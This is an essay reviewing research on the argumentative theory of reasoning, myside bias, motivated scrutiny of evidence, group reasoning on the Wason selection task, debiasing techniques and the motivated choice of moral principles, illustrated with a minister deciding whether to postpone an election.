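Listeners can learn a great deal from other people but risk being misled, so they check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the claim fits what they already know. This caution also makes them reject some claims that are true and useful. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin only tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he says that line A wasn't working this morning, she has a reason she can assess for herself. Martin gets his message across, and Sarah gets information she might otherwise have ignored.

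In their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber added a second function of reasoning, justifying oneself. People give reasons for their actions to protect their reputations and to show others what to expect of them. Mercier and Sperber accept that these reasons are often not what caused the action, so their account is compatible with the confabulated explanations that Haidt collected.

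The theory's predictions follow from what speakers and listeners each need. Suppose Martin wants to rent an apartment in Brooklyn and Sarah wants one in Soho. He will not persuade her by listing the advantages of Soho, so the theory predicts that he will mostly think of arguments for Brooklyn. This tendency to find mostly arguments for one's own position, and to rate them too highly, is myside bias, which many psychologists call confirmation bias. It should favor Martin's own claims rather than confirmation in general, so he should also be quick to look for counterexamples to Sarah's claims.

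He should also be lazy. If he says that his commute would be shorter, Sarah might reply that hers would be longer, that she has had the longer commute for years, or that she would have to travel at rush hour. Preparing for every possible reply takes more effort than offering an easy argument and answering whatever objection she makes.

If Sarah listened lazily, poor arguments would mislead her, but if she dismissed everything she disagreed with, she would learn nothing. So listeners should reject weak arguments and accept strong ones, even when the conclusion is unwelcome. If speakers and listeners behave as the theory predicts, people who disagree but want the right answer should do better together than alone, because others will criticize each person's weak arguments. People who already agree have little reason to criticize each other's arguments.

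### The Wason selection task, alone and in groups

The best-known test uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that every card with a vowel also has an even number. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Many people choose E and 4 instead, and only about 10 percent of people working alone get it right.

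In the Wason selection task, people first pick the cards that the rule mentions, rather than trying to confirm the rule. When the rule says that a vowel does *not* have an even number behind it, they still choose E and 4, which is now correct. According to Mercier and Sperber, myside bias comes in afterwards, when people use reasoning to justify the cards they have picked instead of checking their choice.

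People can look for counterexamples when they want to. In a 2002 study, Erica Dawson and colleagues used rules of the form "all members of group A are Y," where Y was a flattering or unflattering stereotype. More than half of the people who belonged to the group and faced an unflattering rule solved the problem, compared with fewer than 20 percent in every other condition. The logic was the same throughout, so these participants probably did better because they wanted the rule to be false.

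Group discussion helps even more. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 percent of students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 70 to 80 percent of those who discussed it in groups. Later studies found smaller but still large gains. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites one in which success rose from 9 to 50 percent and another in which it rose from 20 to 63 percent.

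In the transcripts, most participants changed their answer only after someone had convinced them that it was wrong, so they were not just copying whoever seemed cleverest. Intelligence also correlates only modestly (0.33) with success on the task, so the cleverest member would often be a poor guide. Extra effort is also unlikely to explain why groups do better, because paying individuals for correct answers does little to improve their reasoning. On problems with a demonstrable answer, a single member who has found it can usually persuade the rest, and some groups combine partly correct answers to solve problems that none of their members could solve at first.

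Massolo and colleagues found a limit to these gains. They asked 239 Argentinian undergraduates to judge whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed logically. Half worked alone, and half worked in groups of three to five that had to agree on an answer. Groups were better at recognizing valid arguments (81 percent correct, against 68 percent for individuals) but not at spotting invalid ones (70 percent against 74). One invalid argument had the premises that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but does not follow. On the two arguments of this kind, groups averaged 0.99 correct answers and individuals 1.22. This gap may be due to chance, because the analysis counted each group member separately although members gave a joint answer. Still, discussion did not appear to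 help, and a second study with 115 students again found gains only for valid arguments. A possible explanation under the argumentative theory is that when everyone finds a conclusion plausible, no one wants to attack the argument for it.

Moral questions differ from card puzzles because people often disagree about what would count as a correct answer. Mercier reports that discussion also improves medical diagnoses, forecasts of political events and judicial decisions, where answers are harder to prove but there is usually an agreed standard of accuracy. If two people disagree about whether loyalty matters more than honesty, neither may be able to show the other a counterexample. Professional training may not solve the problem. Haidt thought philosophers might be an exception to his model, but Johnson (2011), in *The argumentative theory of reasoning applies to scientists and philosophers,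 too*, points out that Mercier and Sperber's theory should cover professional reasoners, including Mercier and Sperber themselves, and stresses the dangers of moral reasoning in particular.

### Rejecting one's own arguments

Speakers and listeners usually judge different arguments, so a difference in how strictly they judge might only reflect the quality of the arguments. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, removed this problem by getting people to judge their own arguments without knowing the arguments were theirs. They adapted the choice blindness trick that Johansson and Hall had tried with photographs of faces.

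In the first experiment, 237 Americans recruited online solved five logic problems and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw each problem again with their earlier answer, plus an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's.

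When the researchers explained the trick at the end, 53 percent of participants said they had noticed it. Of those who had not, 56 percent had rejected their own argument. The rate was 66 percent for arguments supporting wrong answers but only 41 percent for those supporting right answers. If participants had merely been sticking to whatever answer the screen attributed to them, the two figures should have been similar.

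A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether participants were equally critical when they wrote the arguments. They gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote a reason for it and could change their answer. Most kept their first answer. In a comparison of 164 first answers, people changed 13 percent of the right ones and 17 percent of the wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance, so writing a justification had hardly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The experimenters later presented participants' own arguments as someone else's. Those who didn't notice rejected 58 percent of them, and again rejected more of the arguments for wrong answers (69 percent) than for right ones (43 percent).

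The results come only from the roughly half of each sample who missed the trick. People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice it, so the remaining participants were weaker at the task. The trick also changed two things at once, making the argument seem to come from someone else and to support an answer the participant thought they had rejected. Trouche and colleagues think disagreement with the conclusion is the more general explanation. In earlier research, people also failed to scrutinize other people's arguments when they agreed with the conclusion.

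The claim that listeners are fair is more controversial than the claim that speakers are biased. Celniker and Ditto found that people's preferences biased their ratings of a study's quality, and much other evidence shows that people scrutinize unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence. Mercier proposes that people assess unwelcome evidence fairly at first, then produce counterarguments to defend rejecting it. If no one answers those counterarguments, they may end up more convinced of their original view. This would explain why discussion changes minds more often than a written message does. But experimenters usually see only the final rating, so it is hard to tell a biased assessment from a fair one followed by a biased defense. Mercier himself lists it as an open question whether prior beliefs bias the initial assessment.

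### What does the speaker gain?

In *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci (2020) accepts that myside bias exists but doubts that the argumentative theory explains it. He grants that people would often benefit from making others believe whatever they want them to believe. But myside bias leads people to argue for what they already believe, which is not always what they want others to believe. If a forager knows where to find food, convincing others could mean more food for everyone or less for the forager. A general tendency to spread one's own beliefs would evolve only if its benefits outweighed its harms overall.

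Dogramaci tests this by asking what evidence each person has. Suppose two people have seen the same sky and disagree about whether it will rain. Either could have misjudged it, so on average the speaker gains nothing by converting the listener. If the speaker knows he has better evidence, he can just share it, and a one-sided search for arguments adds nothing. If he doesn't know whose evidence is better, always pushing his own view will spread his mistakes as readily as his knowledge.

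After reading a draft, Mercier suggested that both people should start by assuming they are right and let their listeners sort the true beliefs from the false ones. Dogramaci replied that he saw no reason this would work better than giving some ground whenever people disagree.

Mercier and Sperber also argue that bias divides up work efficiently. In an example from their book, two engineers must choose between a suspension bridge and a cantilever bridge. If each builds the case for one design and then listens to the other, together they review all the pros and cons, but each finds only half of them. Dogramaci thinks this might be true of bridges, but that the reasons bearing on most everyday choices are not so hard to find, and that when people miss them, it is usually because of myside bias itself. He also asks why people did not evolve to reason well alone, since hunter-gatherers must often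 have faced problems with no one around to argue with.

The evidence on groups shows that one-sided reasoners can correct each other. It doesn't show that this benefit is why the bias evolved, so Dogramaci's objection survives the success of groups on the Wason task. It has less force against claims about what people should do. The minister who postponed an election after a flood has a lot to gain if voters come to share her belief that the vote should wait. But this is because her belief already suits her interests, and myside bias does not explain how she came to hold it. (One proposal is that people deceive themselves because sincere believers are more persuasive.)

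*Replies to Critics* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) responded to commentaries on their book before Dogramaci's paper appeared, and it does not explain how speakers benefit from spreading their existing beliefs. Their answer to Ira Noveck, who asked what would prove them wrong, comes closest. They said that critics could show that people lack the traits the theory describes, for instance by finding that people are deeply biased against good arguments that challenge their views. Critics could also show that myside bias is a by-product of how the mind works in general, or that it fits some other function better. Dogramaci questions whether the bias fits the function they propose, but he suggests no alternative and concludes only that their explanation is incomplete, which seems fair.

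He raises a similar objection to their second function. If the reasons people give for their actions are often not their real motives, it is unclear how hearing those reasons would help anyone decide whom to trust.

### Cushman's account: learning from one's own instincts

Mercier and Sperber explain rationalization by its effects on other people. In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that it also benefits the person who does it. He starts from the fact that habits, instincts and social norms guide behavior alongside reasoning, and that none of them works by calculating which action would have the best results. They may still contain useful information, because past rewards, natural selection or the experience of earlier generations shaped them.

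Suppose a woman walking in a forest at dusk feels uneasy and turns back. She then asks herself what would have made this sensible, and concludes that the path is dangerous. This is a false account of her motives, because she had no such belief when she turned around. But the path may well be dangerous, and she can use that belief to warn a friend or plan another route, which she could not do with a vague unease. Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction" because it turns information in people's instincts into beliefs and desires they can reason with, even though it misstates their motives. People draw similar inferences about others when they work out what someone wants from what he does.

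This would explain why people come to believe the reasons they make up, as the choice blindness participants did when their opinions shifted toward the ones they had argued for. But those opinions came from the experimenters, so the participants had no instinct or habit to learn from. If Cushman is right, the process is useful on average but also operates when there is nothing to learn.

The process could do harm when the original motive is selfish. If the minister delayed the vote to stay in office, her decision is evidence of her ambition, not of the needs of displaced voters. If she concluded that she must have acted for the voters, she would form a false belief about herself and perhaps an exaggerated one about the flood.

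Several psychologists and philosophers raised related objections in commentaries on Cushman's article. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020) denies that rationalization typically takes the form he treats as central, in which someone acts first and then invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. If so, his explanation covers less than he intends and hides some of the damage that rationalizing does. For instance, the minister's staff might prepare her reasons before she acts, to make the delay possible. The purpose of preparing them could not be to extract information from a past act.

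Thomas and Sarnecka reply that rationalization sometimes leads to better decisions by making beliefs *less* accurate. They think its main advantage is that it makes people more predictable to their partners. Someone who explains why she kept a promise and comes to believe her explanation is likely to act on it in the future. This offers one answer to Dogramaci's question about self-justification, because a reason that did not cause the original act can still guide later ones. If the minister has publicly said that she delayed the vote for the sake of displaced people, her opponents can demand a date once those people are home, and the demand will have more effect if she believes what she said.

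### Reasoning alone or with a partner who always agrees

Mercier's predictions for people who reason alone depend on whether they have already made up their minds. Those with a strong opinion should find mostly supporting arguments and accept even weak ones. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents and then find reasons to believe it, although the correct answer is 5 cents. Thinking for longer can make people overconfident, because they accumulate poorly examined arguments. Intelligence and knowledge do not reliably protect against this, and in some studies the best reasoners or the best-informed people were the most biased.

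The argumentative theory predicts that someone torn between two options will choose the one that is easier to defend. Mercier cites shoppers who buy a device that is too complicated for them because they find it hard to justify buying one with fewer features at the same price. In their 2019 replies, Mercier and Sperber predict that having to answer to others will strengthen this kind of error. Kunda reported that people who expect to defend their judgments often think in more complex ways. Both can be true, because expecting an audience may make people think harder while also steering them toward whatever that audience will accept.

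A partner who always agrees does not offer the criticism that makes discussion useful. Mercier predicts that when people who already agree exchange arguments, the arguments accumulate with little scrutiny and the group may move to a more extreme position. Mercier and Sperber connect this to groupthink, which researchers have blamed for the Bay of Pigs invasion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

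The theory gives some reason to expect an agreeable partner to be worse than no partner at all. Someone thinking alone may run out of arguments and begin to doubt her position. An agreeable partner can supply arguments she had not thought of, and because she likes the conclusion she is unlikely to examine them closely, even though they come from someone else. This is an extrapolation, since most of the evidence concerns groups rather than one person with an agreeable partner. The problem should matter particularly for people in authority. Mercier and Sperber note that people have little need to defend beliefs that others accept on their word, so a minister whose staff never question her has little reason to look for good arguments.

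However, partners who agree about a great deal can still help each other. Mercier and Sperber give the example of twelve Quakers in Britain who were united in opposing slavery. The group decided to campaign against the slave trade, although they might have been expected to talk each other into demanding immediate emancipation, which was unrealistic at the time. Mercier and Sperber suggest that the Quakers could argue productively because they agreed on the goal but not on how to reach it.

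People who disagree also need a common interest in finding the right answer, because without one they have little incentive to listen to each other. Practice in arguing with others can improve how people think when they are alone. Mercier reports that students who had debated extensively later wrote more balanced essays that anticipated more counterarguments and used better evidence.

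## Unequal scrutiny of welcome and unwelcome evidence

People who reason alone mostly think of arguments for their own side, and they also tend to check evidence harder when they dislike what it implies. Because of this asymmetric scrutiny, they can reach the conclusion they want even though every check they make is reasonable. Suppose engineers tell a minister who wants to postpone an election that the flooded polling stations will reopen in ten days. She may ask sensible questions about how they know. If they had said ten weeks, she might have accepted the estimate without asking.

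### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

In 1991 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people's wishes affect how much evidence they demand. When they want a claim to be true, they in effect ask "Can I believe this?", and when they want it to be false, they ask "Must I believe this?" *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) explains why this usually gives people the answer they want. All but the most outlandish claims have some support, and little evidence is beyond criticism, so people can nearly always believe what they like and seldom have to believe what they dislike.

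Strict and lenient standards of proof can both be appropriate. A criminal court acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, and a civil court later held him liable for the same deaths, partly because civil courts require less proof. The choice of standard becomes a problem when people's wishes determine it.

The two questions amount to different rules for when to stop looking. Someone who asks whether she *can* believe a claim stops as soon as she finds decent support, while someone who asks whether she *must* believe it keeps going until she finds a flaw or has nowhere left to look. A fair investigator would decide how hard to look before knowing which way the evidence pointed.

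Peter Ditto and David Lopez observed this behavior in experiments in 1992. The psychologist Dan Gilbert describes them in a passage reprinted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. People were told they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a paper strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. People who were hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

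In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards, each with a piece of information about him, and could stop whenever they had reached a firm conclusion. The information was very unfavorable. Participants who liked the student turned over many cards, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

People do not always seek out information that favors what they already prefer. Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, ran three studies of shoppers who were leaning toward a product but had not yet chosen it. The shoppers showed no tendency to look for information that favored that product, whether it was cheap or expensive. A mild preference may not be enough to bias a search, or the bias may begin only once people have committed to a choice.

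### How a long search defeats a strict standard

A small calculation shows how much the stopping rule matters. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that the minister has no good reason to postpone the election, so every argument for doing so is weak. She checks each one, but her checking is imperfect, and a weak argument passes with probability *q*. If she considers *n* arguments and her errors are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one passes is

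1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If someone wrongly accepts one weak argument in ten (*q* = 0.1) and considers three, the chance that she finds a justification is 27 percent, rising to 88 percent if she considers twenty.

| Chance that a weak argument passes (*q*) | 1 argument | 3 arguments | 20 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 6% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 27% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 66% | more than 99% |

She need not lower her standards. She would reject most of the arguments, and might reasonably feel she had been demanding, but she would remember the one that passed and treat it as if it were the only one she had considered. To keep her overall chance of error at 10 percent across twenty arguments, she would have to let through only about one weak argument in 190. Statisticians make a similar correction when a researcher tests many hypotheses, since one of them is likely to look true by chance.

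The same formula applies to an argument she dislikes. If each look at a sound report has a 10 percent chance of turning up an apparent flaw, then after twenty looks she will probably have found a reason to dismiss it.

Real arguments are not independent. Several may rest on the same bad assumption, so a person who sees through one sees through all of them, and the chance rises more slowly with *n*. But a skilled adviser may produce more persuasive arguments, which raises *q*. A person working alone soon runs out of ideas and can consider only a few arguments. A source that can keep supplying them, such as a loyal staff or an AI system, removes that limit.

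### The death penalty experiment

The best-known experiment on unequal scrutiny is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They selected 48 Stanford students, half firmly in favor of the death penalty and half firmly against. Each student read about two studies invented by the researchers, one indicating that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers swapped these methods between groups of students, so neither conclusion was always supported by the better method.

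The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, rating both negatively but the one they disliked much lower.

The order of events fits a stopping rule. At first the students saw only a short statement of each result, and both groups reported moving in the direction it pointed. Then they read about the method, other researchers' criticisms of it and the replies. Once they had flaws to point to, they moved back toward their own side. By the end, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favorable to the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points less favorable. Lord and colleagues concluded that the same mixed evidence had driven the two groups further apart, which they called attitude polarization.

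The finding about ratings has held up better than the one about polarization. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and obtained ratings very close to the originals. But they argue that the design could never have shown that evidence pushes people apart, because every student read the same mixture and there was no comparison group. The students also estimated how much their own views had changed, and no replication that compared attitudes measured before and after has found polarization. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, both supporters and opponents moved toward the position their evidence favored.

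Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people, but not many, become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. They suggested that researchers had also counted as more extreme people who began with no real opinion and formed a moderate one.

People can rate an unwelcome study harshly and still let it change their minds a little. Unequal scrutiny seems to weaken the effect of unwelcome evidence more often than it reverses that effect.

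### What people do with unwelcome arguments

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) examined what people do while they read, which ratings do not reveal. Their two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, used arguments about gun control and affirmative action from the publications of interest groups and political parties.

In one task, students could read eight of 16 arguments, each hidden behind a button labeled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association. Taber and Lodge asked them to be even-handed because they would have to explain the issue to other students. Politically knowledgeable students still chose sources on their own side 70 to 75 percent of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for instance, typically read six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

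In another task, Taber and Lodge asked students to rate four arguments for a policy and four against, and repeatedly told them to set their feelings aside and be as objective as possible. Students with strong opinions or good political knowledge still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. The computer also timed the students' reading without their knowledge. On average, students spent only a second or two longer on opposing arguments, but those with strong opinions or good political knowledge spent 25 to 50 percent longer.

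In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked students to write down their thoughts, to find out how they had used the time. Students listed many more thoughts about opposing arguments than about arguments they agreed with, and almost all their thoughts about opposing arguments were attacks on them. Edwards and Smith (1996) had proposed a mechanism for this, in which people deliberately search their memory for material to undermine an argument that conflicts with their beliefs.

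Taber and Lodge did find polarization, using direct measures before and after the reading. They think other researchers missed it by using bland arguments and crude scales on which people with extreme views had no room to move further. The polarization appeared among knowledgeable students and among those whose reading had been most one-sided. But these comparisons involved only about 40 students each, and the experiments had no group that read nothing or read only one side, so Guess and Coppock's objection applies to this study too.

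People can also change the kind of check they make rather than how long they spend on it. Hutmacher and colleagues describe how someone might compare a politician she dislikes with how politicians ought to behave, and one she likes with how politicians usually do behave. Both comparisons are legitimate and take about the same effort. Hutmacher and colleagues suspect that people do both, spending more effort on unwelcome evidence and holding it to a stricter standard.

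### When harder scrutiny is reasonable

A person may have good reason to check bad news more carefully. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 people have the deficiency and that the saliva strip is wrong one time in ten (both numbers are invented). It will correctly identify 45 of the 50 people with the deficiency and wrongly identify 95 of the 950 without it. Someone with a bad result therefore has only a 32 percent chance of having the deficiency (45 out of 140), while someone with a good result has a chance of less than 1 percent. It makes sense to doubt the bad result and accept the good one, even for a person who is indifferent to her health.

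Surprising evidence is more likely to be mistaken, and bad news is often surprising, so people may scrutinize bad news more closely without being motivated to reject it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made this criticism of experiments on political reasoning. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, think it applies to disputes over climate change. Someone who already distrusts climate scientists may reject their reports while sincerely trying to be accurate.

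In 2008 the philosopher Thomas Kelly defended the behavior of people like the Stanford students. Nobody has time to examine everything, and scientists with a well-supported theory rightly spend more time on results that conflict with it. If a student finds a real flaw in a study, she has a reason to discount it and would be unreasonable to ignore that reason. Two people who start with opposite views could each find real flaws in the other's evidence and move further apart without either making a mistake.

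This defense leaves out the person's evidence about her own search. A health inspector who visits only the restaurants he dislikes will find dirt only in those restaurants. Even if he is right about every one of them, he can't justifiably conclude that his favorites are cleaner. Similarly, a student who has examined one study closely and skimmed the other should allow for the flaws she would probably have found in the second by reading it as closely. People could do this if they noticed that they were searching unequally, but Taber and Lodge argue that they are largely unaware of it.

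Another philosopher, Kevin Dorst, argued in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that such a drift can be reasonable even when people can see it coming. His argument depends on a search for flaws giving clearer results when it succeeds than when it fails. For example, if a person is asked whether any English word fits the pattern P_A_ET and thinks of "planet," she knows the answer for certain. If nothing comes to mind, she cannot tell whether there is no such word or she has missed it, so she should change her opinion only a little.

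Dorst ran an experiment with a coin toss. Some participants received a solvable puzzle if the coin had landed heads and an unsolvable one if it had landed tails, and the others received the reverse. People who solved their puzzle became sure of how the coin had landed, while people who failed moved only modestly toward the opposite result. On average, the two groups ended up leaning toward opposite results, though neither had any reason to prefer heads or tails. If people look for flaws mainly in the other side's arguments, the same process could drive them apart politically without any wishful thinking.

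Kelly and Dorst show that unequal scrutiny and growing disagreement do not prove irrationality, but they do not show that people actually scrutinize evidence for such good reasons. To show that, researchers need to separate what people want to be true from what they expect to be true.

### Separating wishes from expectations

The experiments by Dawson and colleagues show how difficult it is to separate the effect of wanting a claim to be false from the effect of already doubting it. In one, people did better on the Wason selection task when the rule was an unflattering stereotype about their own group, which the researchers attributed to a wish to disprove it. But a woman testing the rule that all women are bad drivers may already know it is false because she drives well herself. People do better at this task when they strongly suspect the rule is wrong, whether or not they want it to be.

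Dawson and colleagues ruled out familiarity as an explanation, because people who tested flattering stereotypes about their own group did no better than others. Knowledge of counterexamples could still explain the result, since people may be quicker to think of themselves as an exception to an insult than to a compliment.

Their other experiment, with 44 students, largely avoids the problem. A questionnaire sorted the students into people with high or low "emotional lability," meaning how strong and changeable their emotions are. The students then tested the rule that everyone with high (or low) lability in a group of monks and rabbis had died early. When the rule linked their own type to early death, 46 percent chose the right cards, compared with 10 percent when it linked the other type to early death. The students had learned their type minutes earlier, so they had little private knowledge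 about it. They may still have thought they were unlikely to die early, but that belief would itself be partly a hope. Only 13 students chose the right cards, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The experiment also shows that unequal scrutiny can help people reason well, since the students who disliked the rule reasoned correctly and the others did not. Dawson and colleagues think that the successful students were thinking "this can't be right" rather than applying a general method, so they would probably do no better on a neutral puzzle afterwards. They add that people who dislike a claim will usually accept it if the evidence is strong enough.

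Thaler separated wishes from expectations more completely by using messages that told a strict Bayesian nothing about their source. He found that people were biased toward news that suited their party. They also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them, but only on topics where he expected motives to play a part. After reading messages that should have taught them nothing, people were more likely to move their answers away from the average answer than toward it.

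Earlier experiments had used ordinary informative messages. Of eight that Thaler cites, three found that people adjust their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and five did not. He suggests that people in these experiments respond too weakly to news of any kind, which makes it hard to detect a smaller difference between their responses to good and bad news.

Thaler's experiment shows that wishes affect which sources people trust. It does not show that extra scrutiny produces this effect, because he did not observe how long people thought or what they looked for. The evidence for extra scrutiny comes from experiments like Taber and Lodge's, where wishes and expectations are hard to tell apart. Each claim is well supported separately, but no single experiment described here shows that wishes affect trust through extra scrutiny.

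### Are skilled reasoners more biased?

If people look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike, those who are good at finding flaws might be the most biased. Taber and Lodge's results suggested this was true of people with more political knowledge. Dan Kahan and colleagues made the same claim about people with more mathematical skill, based on an experiment with 1,111 Americans, published in 2017.

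Some participants saw a table of results for a skin cream. In one version, 223 people who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 percent of users improved, compared with 84 percent of non-users, but at a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns.

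People with strong mathematical skills did better on the skin cream table. On the gun table, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics than when it did not, and this gap was wider than it was among people with weaker skills. Kahan's explanation, which he called motivated numeracy, is that skilled people do the extra calculation only if the obvious answer is unwelcome. Researchers later gave similar tables to elected politicians.

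Later studies have not supported the claim about skill. A larger preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not reproduce the wider gap among skilled people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. In three studies by McKenna and Dunning (2024), 2,799 people interpreted data on gun control. Participants again reached the correct conclusion more often when it suited their politics, but McKenna and Dunning concluded that selective use of statistical skill did not explain this.

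So politics affects how people read such tables, but there is little reason to think that being good with numbers makes this bias stronger or weaker. Hutmacher and colleagues report that studies of scientific reasoning ability and open-mindedness also have mixed results, with some finding less bias among people who score higher on these measures and others finding more.

### Bias on the left and the right

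*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In each experiment, people evaluated otherwise identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. The average bias was a correlation of 0.245 (a *d* of about 0.5), a medium effect. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, too small a difference to matter. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bias Is Blind*, the pattern was consistent across political topics and for judgments of both scientific findings and policies.

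Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied in *False Equivalence*, published in the same journal, that most of these experiments cannot separate bias from the reasonable use of prior beliefs. If so, similar averages do not show that the two sides are equally irrational, because one side's prior beliefs might rest on better evidence. Baron and Jost also cited other research in which conservatives scored higher than liberals on traits such as dogmatism.

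Their first objection is good, and it affects the size of the bias as well as the comparison. Part of that *d* of 0.5 probably reflects sensible doubt about surprising results, but some of it is likely wishful, since Thaler removed the role of prior beliefs and still found a bias. The second objection is about general habits of mind. Dogmatic people might be expected to judge evidence more unfairly, but the pooled experiments measured unfair judgment more directly than a personality test can.

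### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair does little to reduce this bias, which persisted among Taber and Lodge's students despite repeated instructions. A more specific instruction works better. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with three groups. One received the original instructions, and another was told to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. The third had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

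The students told to be unbiased were as biased as those given no special instructions. Those who considered the opposite result rated the two studies about equally well and did not report moving further toward their own side. A likely reason is that people already believe they are being fair, so an instruction to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Considering the opposite gives them a new question: "Would I have accepted this method if the result had gone the other way?" Someone who had been asking whether she *can* believe a study must then apply the standard she would have used if she had disliked the result.

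Similar instructions have helped with other errors. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing someone else's estimate. The estimate influenced their valuations, but less so if they first had to say what might be wrong with it. The technique can backfire if people have to list too many reasons or alternatives. In a 2002 study of hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been inevitable, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people to list ways a historical battle could have ended differently. Those who had to think of ten saw the actual result as more inevitable than those who had to think of two, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there were few.

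Hutmacher and colleagues report that two other remedies, feedback about one's own bias and rewards for accuracy, can each reduce motivated reasoning to some degree. According to an article on a University at Buffalo site, making people aware of how much they follow their party's position reduced this tendency in some cases.

All these methods depend on someone choosing to use them, and people have the least reason to look for objections to a conclusion they like. Blinding, which Celniker and Ditto used to measure bias, avoids this problem because people cannot adjust their standards to suit a result they have not seen. Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, found that it also reduces partisan bias. The minister could do something similar by writing down, before the engineers report, how many polling stations would have to stay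 closed, and for how long, to justify a delay. She could still change the threshold afterwards, but her opponents would notice if they had a copy.

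## Choosing the moral principle that fits the conclusion

A minister who wants to postpone an election needs both a report of flooded polling stations and a moral principle that makes the flooding a reason for delay. She could argue that displaced citizens have a right to vote that outweighs any timetable, or that a short delay does less harm than a botched election. If a delay would hurt her, she could argue that a government must keep to the date whatever happens. Most people accept all three principles to some degree, so she can pick the one that suits her without saying anything she thinks is false.

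Consequentialist and deontological principles often conflict. Under consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best results. Under deontology, some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong in themselves, even when they would lead to better results.

### Counting lives or refusing to sacrifice anyone

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, tested whether people's politics affect which kind of principle they use. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when deciding whether to harm him for the greater good. Eighty-seven percent said race should not matter, and 87 percent said the same of nationality. Liberals and conservatives did not reliably differ in their answers. The researchers then varied the victim's race and nationality.

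In one study, 88 students read about someone who pushes a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Half read that the man was Tyrone Payton and the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic, and the others that he was Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated the act and a few general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people. Liberals were more willing to endorse sacrificing one person to save many when the man was Chip, while more conservative students answered much the same in both versions. A second study, with 176 people, changed only the name of an injured man thrown from a sinking lifeboat, and the pattern was the same. When the researchers asked some of these people whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, 92 percent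 said no.

In a study of 144 students early in the Iraq War, conservatives found an attack that unintentionally killed civilians more acceptable when Americans attacked and Iraqi civilians died than when Iraqi insurgents attacked and American civilians died. Liberals showed no reliable difference.

In the last study, students who had unscrambled sentences with patriotic words accepted Iraqi deaths more readily than students who had unscrambled sentences about multiculturalism. This study deserves little weight because it relied on priming, and the original experiment behind that method did not replicate.

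The other studies are more believable, but they are small, and several key results only just reach the usual threshold for publication. No other team seems to have published a direct replication. The researchers also averaged ratings of the act with ratings of the general statements, so some of the shift may reflect how people judged the case rather than which principle they endorsed.

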